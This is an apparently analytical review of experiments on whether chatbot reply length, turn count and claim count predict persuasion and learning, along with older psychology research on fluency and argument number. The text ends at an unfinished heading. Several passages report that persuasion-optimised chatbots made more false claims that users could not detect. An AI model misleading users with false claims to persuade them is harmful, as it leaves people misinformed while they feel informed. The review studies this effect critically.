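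The relationship is far from proportional, though. The constrained chatbot wrote 82% fewer words and made about two-thirds fewer claims, yet it kept roughly 70% of the persuasive effect. The difference of 25 claims works out to about 0.17 points per claim, little more than half the 0.30 that Hackenburg and colleagues found. This is what one would expect if the first few claims matter most. The newer paper plots claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling covers the same distance. Based on these two chatbots, doubling the number of claims seems to add about 2.6 points.

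The biggest problem with the experiment is that it changed speed and length together. Participants who waited a minute and a half between replies had time to think of counterarguments or lose interest. The wait may also have changed how they saw the chatbot, since they rated the constrained version as more human. The paper raises the possibility that long, fast replies give people less opportunity to evaluate what they read. The delay could therefore account for some of the 4.2 points. Another group with short, instant replies would have helped to separate the effects of speed and length.

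Forty-three of the debaters came back for a second round after practising with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They made 54% more claims than before, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. This isn't strong evidence against the importance of claims, because the increase was just 1.6 claims per conversation.

An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The constrained chatbot made about 12, in messages of similar length, but was only as persuasive as the debaters. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or they may have gained more from things a claim count leaves out, such as good questions. Either way, claim count seems safer for comparing versions of one chatbot than for comparing different kinds of persuader.

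### Shorter replies without the wait

Costello and colleagues shortened a chatbot's replies without slowing them down. In their first experiment, with 1,290 believers in conspiracy theories, they told one version of the chatbot to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive", another to inform people rather than persuade them, and a third to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Every version wrote three replies per conversation. They measured how far participants' belief fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

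| Version | Total words | Claim count | Claims per 100 words | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,226 | 26.5 | 2.15 | 10.9 points |
| Inform only | 1,340 | 33.4 | 2.45 | 11.6 points |
| Concise | 588 | 17.7 | 3.02 | 13.8 points |
| No facts | 829 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 3.8 points |

The concise chatbot wrote half as many words as the standard one and made a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effect. If anything, its effect was slightly larger. The chatbot without facts wrote 40% more words than the concise one but had less than a third of its effect. Of the four chatbots, the concise one wrote the fewest words and had the largest measured effect.

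This is just about compatible with the experiment with the debaters, although the two seem to conflict at first. If doubling the number of claims adds 2.6 points, going from 26 claims to 18 should reduce the effect by about 1.5 points. After adjusting for participants' initial beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimate that the concise version's effect was between 1.5 points smaller and 6.9 points larger than the standard version's, so a reduction of that size is at the very edge of the range. Their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, and changing belief in a conspiracy theory isn't quite the same as changing a political opinion.

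The kind of content the chatbots cut probably matters more. When told to be brief, the conspiracy chatbot kept nearly all its rebuttals and dropped most of the rapport-building, such as validating the person's feelings and looking for common ground. It still had almost 200 words per reply. At 55 words per reply, the constrained political chatbot would have had to drop claims even after removing every pleasantry. Shortening a reply may do little harm while there is padding to remove, but start to hurt once arguments have to be cut.

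In this experiment, claims per 100 words ranked the four versions correctly by persuasiveness, and the total number of claims didn't. The reverse happened with the constrained political chatbot. The order of the top three versions may well be due to chance, since their effects aren't reliably different. Still, neither measure has predicted persuasion consistently across experiments. The chatbot that most clearly failed to persuade made very few claims by either measure, but it was also the only one instructed to avoid reasoning, so the lack of facts may not fully explain the result.

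Smaller differences in length seem to matter even less. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a version of the assistant that added a sentence of background and longer bullet points wrote about 119 words per answer instead of 98. Answer length did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for which version people used. This is weak evidence, because most of the variation in length was between versions and little was left within each one to compare.

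Claim counts are also hard to compare between studies. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found 2.01 claims per message, which isn't directly comparable with the 0.70 in the earlier political experiments. They suggest that their newer model is the most obvious reason for the nearly threefold difference.

The 0.70 is an average over eight prompts and many weak models, while their chatbot used only the information prompt. With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, which is over three per message if those conversations lasted about seven turns. The standard conspiracy chatbot made almost nine per reply, though a different model was used to count them. An auditor can't apply a threshold from one study, such as ten claims per conversation, to another chatbot.

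### True and false claims

A claim count includes false claims, and these seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Counting only the accurate claims reduced the share of variation in persuasion accounted for from 89% to 75%.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. Asking users whether they learned something therefore doesn't help an auditor tell which users were informed and which were misled.

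Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of falsehood more directly by telling one model to use made-up information. This didn't make it more persuasive, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt. Better evidence comes from their comparison of all the conditions, in which inaccurate claims gave no extra persuasive advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. False claims appear to be a by-product of making many claims.

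Making a chatbot more persuasive can also make it less accurate. With the information prompt, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the chatbot made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% for the whole study. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

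More claims don't have to mean more errors. With the same prompt, the chatbot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested was about 95% accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by almost 5 percentage points and persuasion stayed the same. But a claim count doesn't measure accuracy, so an auditor could use it to predict changes of opinion quite well without knowing whether users knew more afterwards.

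### Claims delivered and claims absorbed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* offers three possible reasons why the number of claims predicts persuasion, but its data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

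These explanations have different implications for learning. If each claim adds a little, people must take in many of them, and claim count could be a reasonable guide to what they absorb. If one good argument is enough to change someone's mind, that person could ignore the rest. And if people respond to the number of claims itself, they needn't remember any of them.

The second explanation can predict much the same results as the first. If each claim has a one-in-ten chance of convincing a given person, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 72% for 12 claims and 98% for 37. The ratio between those percentages is close to the ratio between the constrained and unconstrained chatbots' persuasive effects. This match isn't evidence for the explanation, because a formula with one adjustable number can always fit one ratio. But it shows that the results are compatible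 with each person taking in only one of 37 claims.

Participants' own explanations are also inconclusive. Costello and colleagues asked people why the chatbot had or hadn't persuaded them, and those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic. This makes it less likely that they responded to length alone, but people can praise evidence without being able to repeat any of it.

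People may also not have been able to absorb everything. Conversations in the debaters' experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes, so 37 claims works out to a new one about every 23 seconds, including the time participants spent typing. The paper acknowledges that such a stream could leave people "drowning in information" and unable to tell what matters most. None of these experiments tested what participants knew afterwards, so the claim counts measure how much information the chatbots delivered, not how much participants absorbed.

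## Whether length or turns predict what people remember

Alavi and colleagues compared the scores on their next-day quiz with the word and turn counts in the logs. They concluded that such counts "should not be assumed to proxy objective learning". This advice is sensible, but the study is too small to show that the counts and learning are unrelated.

### The same five facts in three formats

The study compared an essay (14 people), a chatbot (14) and a text-based game (15). Each person got one format and one topic, either recycling or public transport. All three formats used the same five facts to persuade people, for example that recycling a ton of paper saves about 17 trees. In the transport game, players took the role of a character trying to win over a city before a council vote, and came across the facts in a folder of notes or heard them from a volunteer.

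After every reply from the chatbot or the game, a second model checked which facts had come up, and the software put the missing ones back into the instructions. The button for ending the session worked only once all five facts had appeared. So everyone saw the same tested facts, no matter how much other text they read.

| | Chatbot | Game | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score the next day (out of 5) | 2.93 | 2.60 | 2.07 |
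| Perceived learning (out of 5) | 4.29 | 3.30 | 4.07 |
| Total words | 534 | 1,892 | – |
| Words per reply | 64 | 131 | – |
| User turns | 7.25 | 13.62 | – |
| Words written by the user | 151 | 41 | – |
| Session length | 9.6 minutes | 13.1 minutes | – |

Total words were a poor measure of information transfer here. The game's players got three and a half times as much text as the chatbot's users, took nearly twice as many turns and stayed longer, but scored slightly lower.

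None of the differences in quiz scores is statistically significant, though, and the scores include prior knowledge and lucky guesses. Someone who knew nothing and picked at random among the four substantive answers would average 1.25 out of 5, and the essay readers averaged less than one point more. Most participants were young, and the researchers recruited them through a university and by word of mouth. Many already recycled or used public transport often. Since nobody took the quiz beforehand, a few well-informed people in one group could have produced the gaps.

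The paper emphasises that people who played the game felt they had learned less than people who read the essay, but remembered more. The difference in their quiz scores was about half a question, which could easily be chance. The chatbot came first of the three formats on both perceived learning and the quiz, so an auditor who used perceived learning to pick the best format would have picked the one with the highest quiz score.

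### How much 25 logs can show

Alavi and colleagues correlated eight log measures, including turns, words and session length, with quiz scores and participants' ratings. They found no meaningful association between any log measure and quiz scores. They list only correlations with a p-value below 0.05 before correction, and none of those involve the quiz, so the quiz correlations themselves are unknown.

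How large a true correlation the study could have missed depends on the number of people in the analysis, which seems to be 25, although 29 used the chatbot or the game. The study reports a correlation of −0.396 with a p-value of 0.0498, which matches a sample of 25. The average turn counts also fit 12 chatbot users (87 turns in all) and 13 game players (177 turns).

If the observed correlation were exactly zero, its 95% interval would be approximately:

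± tanh(1.96 / √(n − 3)) = ± tanh(1.96 / √22) = ± 0.40

Here n is the number of people, and the function tanh converts the result back to the scale of a correlation. The study had only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation near 0.4, so finding nothing does not rule one out. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 47 people, and the same chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 would have required nearly 200.

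This study can't rule out a correlation of 0.4 between total words and scores. A correlation of that size would account for only 16% of the variation in scores, so total words would still be a poor guide to what any one person learned, but it would be useful to an auditor comparing large groups of users.

The main analysis also combined two very different formats, the chatbot and the game. Most of the variation in total words was between the formats, which can hide a relationship within each. Suppose the standard deviations within each format were 330 for total words and 1.3 for quiz scores. By Robinson's formula, even a correlation of 0.5 within each format would then shrink to about 0.10 when the two are combined. The researchers also analysed the formats separately, but with only 12 or 13 people in each, the confidence interval around a correlation of zero widens to nearly ±0.6.

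Mixing the formats probably also explains most of the correlations that the study did find. Seven of the eight log measures correlated with perceived learning before correction. People felt they had learned less when the system wrote more (−0.53) and when there were more turns (−0.40), and felt they had learned more when they wrote more themselves (+0.48). But the game had more text, more turns and less writing by users than the chatbot, and its players gave lower ratings, so the correlations may show only that people felt they learned less from the game. Among chatbot users alone, no log measure correlated with perceived learning, even before correction.

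None of the correlations survived a correction for the number of tests. With eight log measures and about a dozen outcomes, chance alone would produce around five p-values below 0.05, and the combined analysis had eight. (The paper's methods section says that the researchers applied no formal correction, while the results section describes one.)

The paper suggests that log measures relate more closely to how people experience a conversation than to what they retain, but there is little support here for either half of that comparison. Its practical advice still holds, because anyone who wants to use turn count as a measure of learning needs evidence that it works, and this study provides none.

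### Why the extra words could only be padding

The number of facts a person remembers from a conversation can be broken down as follows:

facts remembered = facts delivered × share read × share remembered of those read

In the political experiments, chatbots that wrote more also made more claims. Alavi and colleagues fixed the number of claims at five. The average game contained 1,358 words besides those stating the five claims, and these could affect the quiz score only by changing how much people read or how well they remembered it.

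The design also limited how much turn count could vary. The researchers told the chatbot to keep its replies short and to include at most one fact in each, so it needed at least five replies to cover the list. Its users took 7.25 turns on average, not many more than the minimum.

The findings on length therefore don't conflict. In the experiment with elite debaters, the constrained chatbot made about 12 claims in 350 words, and the unconstrained one made 37 claims in 1,900 words. If people remembered half of the constrained chatbot's claims and a quarter of the unconstrained one's (both invented figures), they would remember six claims from the first and about nine from the second. Word count would then correctly rank the chatbots by how much people learned, even though people remembered a smaller share of the longer text. So length could predict learning when longer responses contain more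 claims.

An auditor therefore needs to know what the extra words consist of before using length as a measure. Counting claims helps but isn't enough, because a story or example that adds no claims could still help people remember a fact. A study this small couldn't detect a modest benefit of that kind.

### When longer conversations went with learning

Turn count did predict knowledge for some people in a larger study. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations that 152 people in the United States and India had with a chatbot about a party's policies on issues such as crime, air quality and unemployment. The chatbot acted as a tutor and was not instructed to persuade. Participants answered the same knowledge questions immediately before and after each conversation, so the study measured gains rather than just final scores. It didn't test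 whether they still knew the answers a day later.

Conversations with more turns were associated with larger knowledge gains among people who often used words such as "realize", "understand" and "think", which the researchers treat as signs of insight. The same was true among people with high *political efficacy*, meaning they felt able to understand and take part in politics. Among people low on either measure, the number of turns was not reliably related to learning.

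The tutor's instructions may help to explain this. The tutor had a list of key concepts, based on the test questions, and covered them one at a time, so an extra turn could bring another piece of tested information. That was much less likely in the study by Alavi and colleagues because their chatbot had only five facts to cover. After five turns, the tutor summarised the discussion and asked whether the user wanted to stop. Participants sent about five messages per conversation on average, so the longer conversations probably came largely from people who chose to carry on. The researchers didn't randomise length, and they describe their results as associations.

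Two groups of users could have the same average turn count but learn quite different amounts. An auditor could at least estimate insight from the words in the log and check whether long conversations come from reflective users. Measuring political efficacy would require a survey.

Furniturewala and colleagues also examined *explanatory richness*, the proportion of the chatbot's output that explained something. They report that it affected knowledge only through users' "cognitive engagement", which they measured from the words users wrote, not from turns or minutes. They used software to count words in categories such as insight, cause, certainty and tentativeness, then combined the counts into a single score for each user's messages. The score is a rough measure, because "I think you're wrong" and "I think I understand" both contain an insight word.

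The result is less encouraging than the paper's wording suggests, because the effect through engagement was negative (z = −2.25). Either users who got richer explanations were less engaged, or more engaged users gained less knowledge. The overall association between explanatory richness and knowledge was also negative, though not statistically significant (z = −1.64), which is poor support for the idea that more explanation leads to more learning. Users who got richer explanations did gain more confidence in their understanding (z = 4.58), so an auditor who asked users how well they understood an issue might have concluded that the explanations were working.

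### Chatbots and web search

The largest trials of political knowledge didn't analyse words or turns. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in the UK. In the main trial, participants used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19), and the other two topics served as a comparison. Before and after the research, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

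Researching a topic made people agree slightly more with true statements and slightly less with false ones, by around 0.1 to 0.2 points. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect of researching a topic was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02.

"As effectively" is a little too strong, however. The researchers decided in advance to treat a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. The trial shows no sign of a difference, but it doesn't establish equivalence by the researchers' standard.

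Follow-up trials found no detectable change when the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade people or to flatter their existing views. The persuasive version had to use only true information and logical arguments. This suggests that a chatbot can argue for one side without making people less informed, but it doesn't cover chatbots that get facts wrong in order to persuade, as some did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The findings also concern older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the trials, notes that the pattern could change with new releases.

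Agreement with a statement is also an imperfect test of knowledge, and some of the answers marked as correct are questionable. The list of true statements includes "Today, 50% of UK energy is already provided by renewables", which is about right for electricity but much too high for energy as a whole. The list of false statements includes one saying that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had minimal effect on death rates, but some have claimed this. A chatbot that corrected its users on either point would have lowered their scores.

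These trials measured engagement only by time. People spent 17.9 minutes on their two topics with a chatbot and 19.8 minutes with a search engine. The knowledge scores show no clear difference between the two, but an auditor who used minutes to measure learning would have put search ahead. Saving time is one of the main reasons to use a chatbot, so a shorter session may mean it works well.

### Right answers without a lasting skill

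A user can also accept a chatbot's conclusion without learning how to reach it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked 67 people to judge whether news headlines with images were real or fake. A chatbot with web search then tried to persuade them of the correct answer in up to nine rounds of conversation per item. Afterwards, the participants judged new items alone. They repeated this two and four weeks later.

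With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. This gain mostly shows that people accepted the chatbot's answers, since they were judging the same items they had just discussed with it. When they judged new items alone after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of the decline was on fake items.

This doesn't prove that the chatbot damaged anyone's judgement, because no comparison group did the task without AI, and boredom or fatigue might explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, and the interval (from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise) includes zero. The evidence that people failed to improve is more convincing than the evidence that they got worse. One might have expected some progress after three sessions of practice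 and feedback.

An auditor watching the turn count would have seen nothing wrong. Conversations averaged about nine turns per item throughout, and the total number of message pairs rose from 2,262 in week 0 to 2,475 in week 4. But nearly every conversation reached the nine-turn limit, so turn count barely varied and couldn't predict what people remembered. The study therefore doesn't show whether longer conversations teach more.

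Rani and colleagues correlated accuracy with what the chatbot did in its turns, not with the number of words or turns. When it asked guiding questions, such as which details the user could verify, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but better on new ones afterwards (0.29). When it asked people how confident they were, they did worse afterwards (−0.42). These correlations seem to rest on only 48 observations, and the researchers tested many such strategies, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, the results suggest that two nine-turn conversations can have different effects on what people can do later.

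Spotting a new fake is harder than remembering a fact. In weeks 2 and 4, participants also saw two items from the previous session. These could have shown whether participants remembered the right answers, but the researchers excluded them from the analysis. So people may have remembered what the chatbot told them about particular stories even though they became no better at judging new ones.

### What users say they learned

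The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants in that study as becoming more convinced over the four weeks that the chatbot was teaching them. One had complained in week 0 that the chatbot didn't cite its sources, but wrote in week 4 that "The AI taught me how to identify true information". The paper contrasts such comments with the fall in accuracy, but that fall is an average across all 67 participants, so it doesn't show that these 18 were wrong to think they were learning.

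Taneja, Singh and Goel (2026) allow a clearer comparison in *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* because they report separate scores for each system. In their trial, 124 people with a background in biology studied meiosis, a type of cell division, using a chatbot that answered with text and images, the same chatbot without images, or a search tool for the textbook. Everyone had between 15 and 25 minutes, which kept time nearly equal.

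| | Chatbot with images | Text-only chatbot | Textbook search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queries | 7.26 | 8.29 | 5.27 |
| Average time (minutes) | 17.6 | 18.0 | 17.6 |
| Test score before (out of 10) | 6.92 | 6.91 | 6.98 |
| Test score after (out of 10) | 7.24 | 6.55 | 6.77 |

The text-only chatbot received the most queries, and users rated it as more engaging and easier to use than the search tool, but its users had the lowest average score afterwards. Only the gap between the two chatbots is statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the text-only chatbot taught less than the search tool. Seven of the ten questions in the final test relied on visuals, which put the text-only chatbot at a disadvantage. The two tests had different questions, so the lower numbers in the last row don't mean that people forgot things.

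Even so, the comparison between the two chatbots is a problem for using turn count to measure learning. They differed only in whether they showed images, and people who used the text-only one learned less but sent about one more query each on average. Perhaps they had to ask again about things a diagram would have made obvious. Taneja and colleagues suggest that the ease of conversation may have made people feel they understood more than they did.

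An auditor who tests users instead of asking them also has to allow for what they already knew. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KnowSim*, collected 705 sessions in which people used chatbots to work on competition maths problems or questions from professional fields. In the maths sessions, participants took a test before and after, and the researchers calculated each person's gain as a share of the possible improvement:

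gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

Someone who goes from 2 to 6 out of 10 has a gain of 0.5, because they learned half of what they didn't know. This measure compares beginners and experts more fairly than the raw difference does, but it is unstable near the top of the scale, where going from 9 to 10 counts as a gain of 1.

A short quiz measures each person's learning imprecisely, so a weak correlation between quiz gains and turn counts could mean that turn count is a useless proxy for learning or that the quiz is too imprecise to show a relationship. An auditor would need either longer quizzes or many more users to tell which.

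## How fluency and length make text feel informative

People rarely test themselves after a conversation, so they judge how much they learned by other signs, such as how easy the text was to take in and how much of it there was. A chatbot can produce long, fluent text without conveying anything new, which may partly explain why perceived learning and quiz scores sometimes differ. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with short printed texts and lectures, many of them decades old. These experiments are better evidence that fluency and length make text feel informative than of how strong the effects are in a long chat.

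### Ease and judged truth

*Processing fluency* is how easy a text feels to take in, and psychologists think it affects judgement in three steps. First, a text is easy to process, perhaps because the print is clear or the reader has seen the claim before. The reader then notices the ease, usually without wondering where it came from. Finally, the reader attributes the ease to something else, such as the truth of the claim, the quality of the writing or their own grasp of the subject. The error occurs in this last step, because clear print makes a sentence easier to read whether or not the sentence is true. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, review evidence that ease affects many kinds of judgement, including how much people like things.

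Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones, on a white screen. Some were in red or blue, which are easy to read against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often. The colour of a statement is unrelated to whether it is true, so ease of reading is the most plausible explanation.

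Legibility had a small effect, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, has an average effect of about 0.49. Repetition may also work because people remember having met the claim before and treat that as evidence. Repetition probably matters more than legibility in a chatbot, because a reply that restates an earlier claim adds words and makes the claim more believable but gives the user no new information.

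Legibility may also matter only by comparison. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes the hypothesis that an easy-to-read statement seems truer when it unexpectedly follows several hard-to-read ones. If so, a chatbot whose replies are all equally easy to read would gain little credibility from that within a conversation, though it might still gain some if the user has just given up on a dense policy document.

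People seem to learn from experience to link ease with truth. *Reversing the Truth Effect* reports three experiments. The first found the usual effect, in which people are more likely to judge a statement true if it is easy to process. In the second, a training phase changed how ease and truth went together, and the effect reversed. In the third, people learned from colour contrast that easy statements tended to be false, then applied that lesson to statements that were easy because they had seen them before. The paper argues that people normally trust ease because it tends to go with truth.

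Language models weaken the relationship between fluency and truth because they write false claims as smoothly as true ones. This may be one reason participants in the debaters' experiment were so poor at noticing falsehoods. Users could presumably learn to discount smooth writing, but they would need to find out which claims were false, and a persuasive chatbot is unlikely to tell them.

### Easy lessons that teach less

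Fluency can also distort people's sense of what they have learned. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2013 experiment by Shana Carpenter and others. Students watched a short video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or spoke unclearly, lacked flow and avoided eye contact. Those who saw the poor delivery expected to remember less, but both groups remembered the same amount. A later paper by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues reached the conclusion in its title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

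In an experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard, the teaching method that raised test scores lowered students' sense of how much they had learned. In a class on static equilibrium, one group heard a polished lecture and filled in the answers as the instructor solved example problems. The other group tried the same problems together before getting the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the next class, on fluids. The slides and handouts were identical, so the main difference was whether students had to struggle with a problem before seeing how to solve it.

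After each class, students rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question test. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class outscored about two-thirds of the lecture students but rated their learning lower than about 70% of them did.

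The researchers interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active class disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. Students who agreed more strongly that the instructor was effective also felt they had learned more, and once the researchers controlled for this, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. They take this as evidence that fluency explains the result. It is weaker evidence than the interviews, because students who feel they have learned a lot will naturally call the instructor effective.

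The negative relationship is between teaching methods, and it doesn't imply that the students who felt they had learned most had learned least. How much students felt they had learned matched their test scores more closely among those who already knew more physics. An auditor should therefore be most wary of self-reports when comparing two chatbots that teach differently, or when the users are new to the subject.

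A chatbot that explains everything resembles the lecture, while one that first asks users to work something out resembles the active class and needs more turns. Users could therefore learn more in a conversation with more turns but feel that they learned less. The results on guiding questions in the misinformation study by Rani and colleagues weakly support this.

These effects may be smaller in ordinary use than in experiments. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* argues that contrived differences in legibility are unlikely to harm the way people really study. It recommends research on more realistic differences, such as how clearly an instructor presents the material. A chatbot's style is closer to an instructor's delivery than to the colour of print, so the lecture experiments are more relevant than those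 on legibility. But no commercial chatbot is as unclear as a deliberately unclear lecturer, so two real products probably differ only modestly in fluency.

### The number of arguments as a cue

The *elaboration likelihood model*, by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, is an influential account of when people rely on superficial signs. According to *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986), people elaborate, or think carefully about the arguments in a message, when they have both the motivation and the ability. Motivation depends on things like whether the issue affects them, and ability on things like prior knowledge, distraction and how easy the message is to understand. When either is low, people rely more on *peripheral cues*, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments, which they can use without weighing the arguments themselves.

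Petty and Cacioppo tested this in 1984 by asking students to read arguments for a compulsory comprehensive exam at their university. Some students read three strong arguments, including one that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating. Others read nine weak ones, including one that requiring the exam only of graduate students was like racial discrimination. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) report in *“Top 10” reasons* that students found the three strong arguments more persuasive if they thought the exam would start the next year, but the nine weak ones more persuasive if they thought it was ten years away.

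This comparison changes the number and quality of the arguments together. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) came closer to isolating length. In that study, 120 students first listed what they knew about protecting the environment and what they had done about it. One to two weeks later, they read an interview with a graduate student who was not strongly in favour of protecting it. The interview always contained three arguments, but the long versions averaged about 160 words and the short ones 71 to 83. Other students had rated the two versions as similar in strength and equally easy to understand.

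The table shows opinions afterwards, averaged over strong and weak arguments, on a scale from 1 to 15. Higher numbers mean opinions closer to the speaker's position.

| What the reader could recall about the topic beforehand | Long arguments | Short arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| A moderate amount | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| A lot | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Longer arguments were more persuasive to students who knew little about the topic, but length made no detectable difference to the others. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn the rule of thumb that "length implies strength" because strong cases often include more detail. Readers in all three groups also rated the speaker as more expert when the arguments were long.

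The difference between the knowledge groups could be due to chance, since each group had only about 40 people and the overall test for a difference was not significant. The long versions also contained somewhat more detail, so the added length wasn't all padding. Still, this study comes closer than most chatbot experiments to testing length with the content held constant. If the result holds for chatbots, length would most affect people who know little about the subject. These people may well include many of the undecided voters that campaigns such as the one in Wisconsin try to reach.

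Results from other experiments are mixed. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave 183 students either two or six arguments for sleeping less or for changing the university calendar. Among students who expected to discuss the topic later, six arguments changed opinions by about 3.0 points on a 15-point scale, and two arguments changed them by about 1.3. Among the rest, the changes were about 2.3 and 1.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of arguments had its clearest effect on the students with the most reason to think, which seems to contradict the 1984 result.

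The quality of the additional arguments may explain this. Chaiken drew all of them from one pool, so the longer message probably made a better case, while Petty and Cacioppo's nine arguments were weak. Careful readers could tell in both studies. But the gap between Chaiken's two groups wasn't statistically reliable either, so it may be due to chance.

At least one follow-up, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987), found that the number of arguments had no significant overall effect on any outcome. Students read three or nine arguments of moderate quality, and the experimenters made some of them care about the issue by letting them vote on the questions in their final exam. Involvement had no significant overall effect on any outcome either.

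Adding arguments can make a message less persuasive. Weaver and colleagues showed 34 smokers either an official list of ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest. On a scale from 1 to 7, the smokers' inclination to quit averaged 3.90 after the full list and 5.36 after the short one. In a second study, 107 students were more likely to say they would vote after reading three strong reasons than after reading ten mixed ones. The researchers conclude that readers average the strength of the reasons instead of adding it up, so a weak reason to quit smoking, such as better-smelling clothes, dilutes a strong one, such as avoiding heart attacks. The samples are small and the first difference is surprisingly large, so these studies are weak evidence of how large the effect is.

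When the researchers asked another 34 people to imagine designing the smoking campaign, 88% preferred the list of ten. People who write a chatbot's instructions may similarly assume that more reasons are better. The political experiments partly support this assumption, since the chatbots that made more claims tended to persuade more. A chatbot can choose its next argument to suit what the user has just said, which may prevent the dilution that affects a fixed list.

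*A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) discusses the objection that the model's researchers identify strong arguments by the reactions they produce, so it is unsurprising that these arguments then persuade careful readers. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the model's two routes and propose a single process. An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the number of arguments can serve as a cue in either account.

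### What people remember and what they think

Chaiken also asked students to write down the arguments right after reading them. Students who read two arguments recalled 1.56 correctly on average, or 78%, and those who read six recalled 2.81, or 47%. Tripling the number of arguments therefore increased the number remembered by only 80%. Using length as the measure would have ranked the two messages correctly by how much people remembered, but greatly exaggerated the difference. The gap might have been different a day later.

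Older theories held that people must take in a message's arguments to be persuaded by them. In 1968, the psychologist Anthony Greenwald proposed that people's own thoughts in response to the message matter more. Someone who reads that a new tax will pay for schools might think of their own child's crowded classroom, and later remember that thought and the opinion they formed, but not the sentence about the tax.

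Chaiken's correlations with opinion change fit this view reasonably well:

| | Expected to discuss the topic | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments recalled | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Favourable thoughts about the message | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Unfavourable thoughts about the message | −0.32 | −0.16 |

Recall accounts for about 7% of the variation in opinion change in the first group (0.26 squared) and less than 1% in the second. But with about 90 people in each group, the gap between the correlations for thoughts (0.41) and recall (0.26) is too small to show that thoughts matter more. Students also listed their thoughts after giving their opinions, so some may have been justifying what they had just said. The near-zero correlation for recall in the second group is more informative, because it suggests that people with little at stake can change their minds without remembering the reasons.

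In the environmental experiment, Wood and colleagues found no notable relationship between recall and opinion change, but this is weak evidence because almost everyone remembered at least two of the three arguments. Better evidence is that the students who knew least beforehand changed their opinions most but remembered slightly fewer arguments than those who knew a lot (2.49 versus 2.73).

Unlike a printed message, a chat log contains some of the user's thoughts. A user might add an argument of their own ("that would help my sister") or reject one of the chatbot's ("you would say that").

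### Longer explanations from an AI

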